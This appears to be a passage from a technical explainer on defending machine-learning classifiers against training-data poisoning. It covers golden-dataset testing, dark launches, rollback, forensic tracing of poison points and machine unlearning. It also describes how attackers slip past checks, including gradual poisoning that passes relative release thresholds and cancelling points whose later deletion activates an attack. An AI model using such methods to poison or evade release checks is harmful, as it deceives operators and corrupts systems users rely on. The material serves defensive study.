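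The golden dataset also has to cover each class separately, because an attack on ham, such as the dictionary attack, can improve a filter's results on spam.

### Why class-level damage is easier to detect

If an attack raises the error rate on ham from 2% to 10%, the number of errors in a golden dataset with 1,000 ham messages rises from about 20 to about 100. At a 2% error rate, chance alone would rarely push the count above 30, so the change is hard to miss. Even 100 ham messages would usually be enough to detect it, with about ten errors instead of two.

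If an attack changes only the target's classification, testing on the golden dataset can't reveal it unless the dataset contains the target or something very similar. A larger dataset hardly helps. If the operator picks 100,000 messages at random from 10 million, any given message has a 1% chance of inclusion, and an email that nobody has sent yet has no chance. Side effects may not reveal the attack either, since the attacks by Shafahi and colleagues added only about two errors per 1,000 other pictures.

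A subpopulation attack can also go unnoticed. If the targeted group makes up 0.5% of ham, the golden dataset contains about five of its messages, and four extra errors would look like ordinary variation.

A dark launch covers far more messages but has the same problem. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, half of them ham, and ordinary retraining changes 0.5% of its predictions, or about 5,000 a day. The class-level attack adds about 40,000 changes a day. The instance-level attack adds one, and only if the target arrives during the dark launch. In an A/B test on 1% of users, the target's recipient has a 99% chance of still being on the old model.

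### Looking for likely targets

An operator can guess which inputs attackers might choose and add them to the golden dataset. For a malware detector, these could include operating-system files and popular programs, and for a spam filter, recent messages from banks and other major senders. Misclassifying any of these would do a lot of harm, so the operator may want to block the release of a model that gets even one wrong.

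Rejecting a retrained model for any single misclassification works only for a short list of items from the golden dataset, because retraining on clean data also changes some predictions. If each of 1,000 items has an independent 0.1% chance of becoming misclassified, 63% of clean updates will be rejected. For the rest of the dataset, the operator needs a percentage threshold or a person to review each failure.

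Obvious candidates for such a list are the programs affected by the 2012 attack on Kaspersky Lab, including the Steam games client. But the antivirus system flagged new releases of these programs, so testing it on old releases might not have revealed the problem. The company would have needed to get each new release before its customers installed it.

How similar a test item must be to the target depends on the attack. The focused attack on SpamBayes changes the scores of individual words, so testing an older bid from the same supplier would probably reveal it. Feature collision affects a much narrower range of inputs, so even testing a mirror image of the target would usually miss it.

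The operator can also review changed predictions one by one. At 30 seconds each, 5,000 changes take about 42 hours, so it makes sense to start with the most suspicious ones, such as mail from a sender whose messages have always been ham, or a file whose prediction has gone from harmless to malicious, both with high confidence. Sorting the changes by sender could expose a subpopulation attack on one supplier's invoices. A single email from an obscure sender would probably stay near the end of the review list.

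### Poisoning slowly enough to pass

An operator who compares each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual attack. Suppose the operator rejects a new filter if its error rate on ham is more than 0.5 percentage points above the previous version's. If an attacker raises the rate by 0.4 points a week, every new version passes, and after 20 weeks the rate has gone from 2% to 10%.

An absolute limit on the error rate prevents this. If the operator also rejects any filter above 4%, the attack fails in the sixth week. In a dark launch, the operator can run a trusted model from several months ago alongside the latest two. However, the older that model is, the more its disagreements with them reflect legitimate changes in email. Contributor caps help by limiting how much one update can change the model. None of these measures would reliably expose the preparation for an accumulative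 attack, because accuracy stays almost the same until the trigger batch arrives.

### Rolling back to an earlier model

Bursztein advises operators to develop and test an incident recovery process before they need it. Staff should know whom to call and be able to delay or halt processing while they debug the classifier. An operator who has kept earlier models can also restore one without retraining.

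To choose a version to restore, the operator can run the misclassified email through the saved models to find when the verdict changed, but the poisoning may have started earlier. In the toy spam filter, the sixth poison point changed the verdict, so going back one version would restore a filter that one more submission could break. The same applies after an accumulative attack, because the version before the trigger batch is already fragile.

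*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists comparing a model's weights with a known good version as one technique for investigators with full access. It treats the results as indicators of a cause, not proof, and notes that a model can produce harmful output without any attack.

Rolling back also discards what the classifier has since learned from honest users. If the poison is still in the archive, the next retraining can bring the error back. To prevent that, the operator has to find the poison points, which requires a log of every training example, its label, who submitted it and when.

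### Tracing an error to its cause

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from one misclassified input and search for the training examples responsible. They judge examples in groups, because a single poison point often has little effect by itself:

1. For each training example, the operator calculates how the last layer's weights would change if the network started to forget it.
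2. A clustering method divides the examples into two groups with similar effects.
3. The operator makes a copy of the network forget one group. The copy trains to give every class equal probability on those examples while keeping the usual labels for all the others.
4. If the copy is at least as confident in the mistake as the original network, the group is innocent, and the operator sets it aside.
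5. The operator divides the remaining examples again, and stops when no more innocent groups turn up. The examples left over are the suspected poison.

In tests of the Bullseye polytope attack on CIFAR-10, the network's average loss on the attacker's wrong label was 0.61, equivalent to a probability of about 54%. Forgetting an innocent group lowered the loss to 0.39 (68%), while forgetting a poisoned group raised it to 8.81 (about 0.01%).

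The table shows results for clean-label attacks. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poison, and recall is the share of the poison that the method found.

| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 minutes |
| Bullseye polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 minutes |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 minutes |
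| Gradient matching | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 minutes |
| Backdoor | Malware files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 minutes |

Even in the worst case, the method would miss about 16 of 500 poison points and wrongly flag about eight clean examples. The missed points may contribute little to the attack. In a test with a backdoor triggered by eyeglasses, removing the missed points lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number chosen at random.

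The Deep k-NN filter did far worse on the four image attacks, with precision between 36% and 58%. Starting from a known mistake evidently helps a great deal. Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. When they disguised Bullseye polytope poison as ordinary data, the method's precision and recall stayed at about 95% or higher, and the attack's success rate fell from 86% to 9%.

The method correctly classified 100 ordinary mistakes per data set, and a larger number of evasion attempts, as not caused by poisoning. An attacker might still construct a mistake that incriminates an innocent contributor, so Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm any accusation. The operator also needs the whole training set and the exact input that the network misclassified.

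Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, look for targets before anyone has reported a mistake. A few poison points can change a prediction only if each has an unusually strong influence on it. Leaving out a constant, they estimate the influence of training example i on input t as

influence(i, t) = Σ η (g_i · g_t) / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_t‖)

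The sum runs over versions of the network saved during training. η is the learning rate, g_i is the gradient for the training example, and g_t is the gradient for the input with the label the network finally gave it. Gradient matching makes g_i and g_t point in similar directions, so the attack raises this score. Dividing by the gradients' lengths matters because examples the network has learned well have short gradients, and older methods overlooked those examples.

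Most inputs are weakly influenced by many training examples, so an input with several extremely strong influences is a likely target. The operator removes the most influential examples, retrains, and repeats until the prediction changes. The repair therefore always works for a target the operator has identified, and it often removes very little clean data. In many tests, the influence score flagged every poison example and no clean ones.

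Calculating influences for every message would take a lot of computation, but an operator could do it for the suspicious changes found in a dark launch. Attacks with very few poison points are harder to detect this way. An attacker could also submit examples designed to make the operator delete too much data, so Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting removals and having a person investigate when the limit is exceeded.

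In federated learning, the server never holds the training examples, so Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace a misclassified target to the devices that sent poisoned updates (*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*). Such methods typically require the server to store gradient information during training, as *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out.

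### Removing the poison from the model

The work needed to remove poison depends on how the classifier learns. SpamBayes only counts words, so the operator can undo a poison email exactly by subtracting it from the counts. With partition voting, the operator needs to retrain only the classifiers whose groups contained poison. A model that updates after each example is harder to repair, because the operator has to restore a version from before the first poison point and repeat all later training without the poison.

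Retraining a large neural network from scratch takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning methods adjust the trained network instead, to get the same result with less computation. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods and found that none consistently matched retraining without the poison, even though each was given a complete list of the poison points and could use up to a tenth of the original training computation.

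The simplest repair is to continue training the model on the clean data, which worked better against attacks on overall accuracy than against attacks on single targets. After 1,250 poison points (2.5% of the data) had lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 69.6%, ten more passes through the clean data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% from retraining. The same method typically failed to remove instance-level attacks made with gradient matching. Overall accuracy stayed competitive, so an operator who checked only accuracy would think the repair had worked.

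Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps on the poison points, showed nearly the opposite pattern. It reduced the effect of instance-level attacks on the image network, but when applied after the attack on overall accuracy, it left the network no more accurate than chance.

The failure of continued training also suggests that an instance-level error can survive a lot of later honest data. Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poison moves the weights further than honest examples do, so undoing it takes more steps. It also moves them in directions that honest examples hardly affect, much as honest mail can't correct the score of a word it never contains. The evidence for both explanations comes from linear models, so it is less certain that they account for the failures in deep networks.

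A common test of unlearning asks whether an outsider can still tell that an example was in the training data. Most of the eight methods did well on this test even though traces of the poison remained. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", describes poisoning as a more informative test because it shows whether the model's behaviour has changed.

Some other results are better, though the tests are easier. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) reports perfect accuracy after removing contaminated points from an artificial two-class data set that a linear model can separate. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on CIFAR-10 networks trained with false labels. One method preserved accuracy with 2,500 false labels but not with 5,000.

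### When investigators find only part of the poison

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, show that even full retraining can fail if some poison remains in the archive. They planted a backdoor with 500 poisoned images, 1% of CIFAR-10. Retraining without the identified images made no difference until investigators had found at least 80% of the 500. But when the researchers tested class-level damage by swapping the labels of half the cats and dogs, each additional batch of false labels they removed improved the retrained network.

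They didn't test instance-level attacks, but in experiments by Xu and colleagues, a tenth of the poison was enough for most attacks on easy targets to succeed. If an operator removed 90% of the poison and retrained, the model might still misclassify such a target.

Selective synaptic dampening, an unlearning method, needs only a sample of the poisoned data. It shrinks weights that matter much more for the known poisoned data than for other data. In tests by Goel and colleagues, it removed the backdoor when they had identified just 10% of the poisoned images, but lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by nearly nine points. It did not repair the damage from swapped cat and dog labels, probably because that damage was spread over many weights. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

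Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, add new neurons to the network, steer the effect of the corrupted data into them, and delete those neurons. They tested random false labels, swapped classes and a backdoor, with between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images identified. On average, the repaired CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label to 81% of the corrupted images, compared with 54% after retraining and 35% without any repair. Potion did badly on random false labels and swapped classes. None of these tests included an instance-level attack on an unaltered input, so it is unclear whether the method would help against one.

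Attackers can also exploit the repair process. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who submits poison points together with others that cancel their effect, so the model behaves normally and passes its release tests. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the cancelling points, and the attack takes effect when the model retrains without them. Operators therefore need to test a model again after any deletion, including one that a user requested for privacy reasons. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison that makes unlearning slow and compute-intensive.
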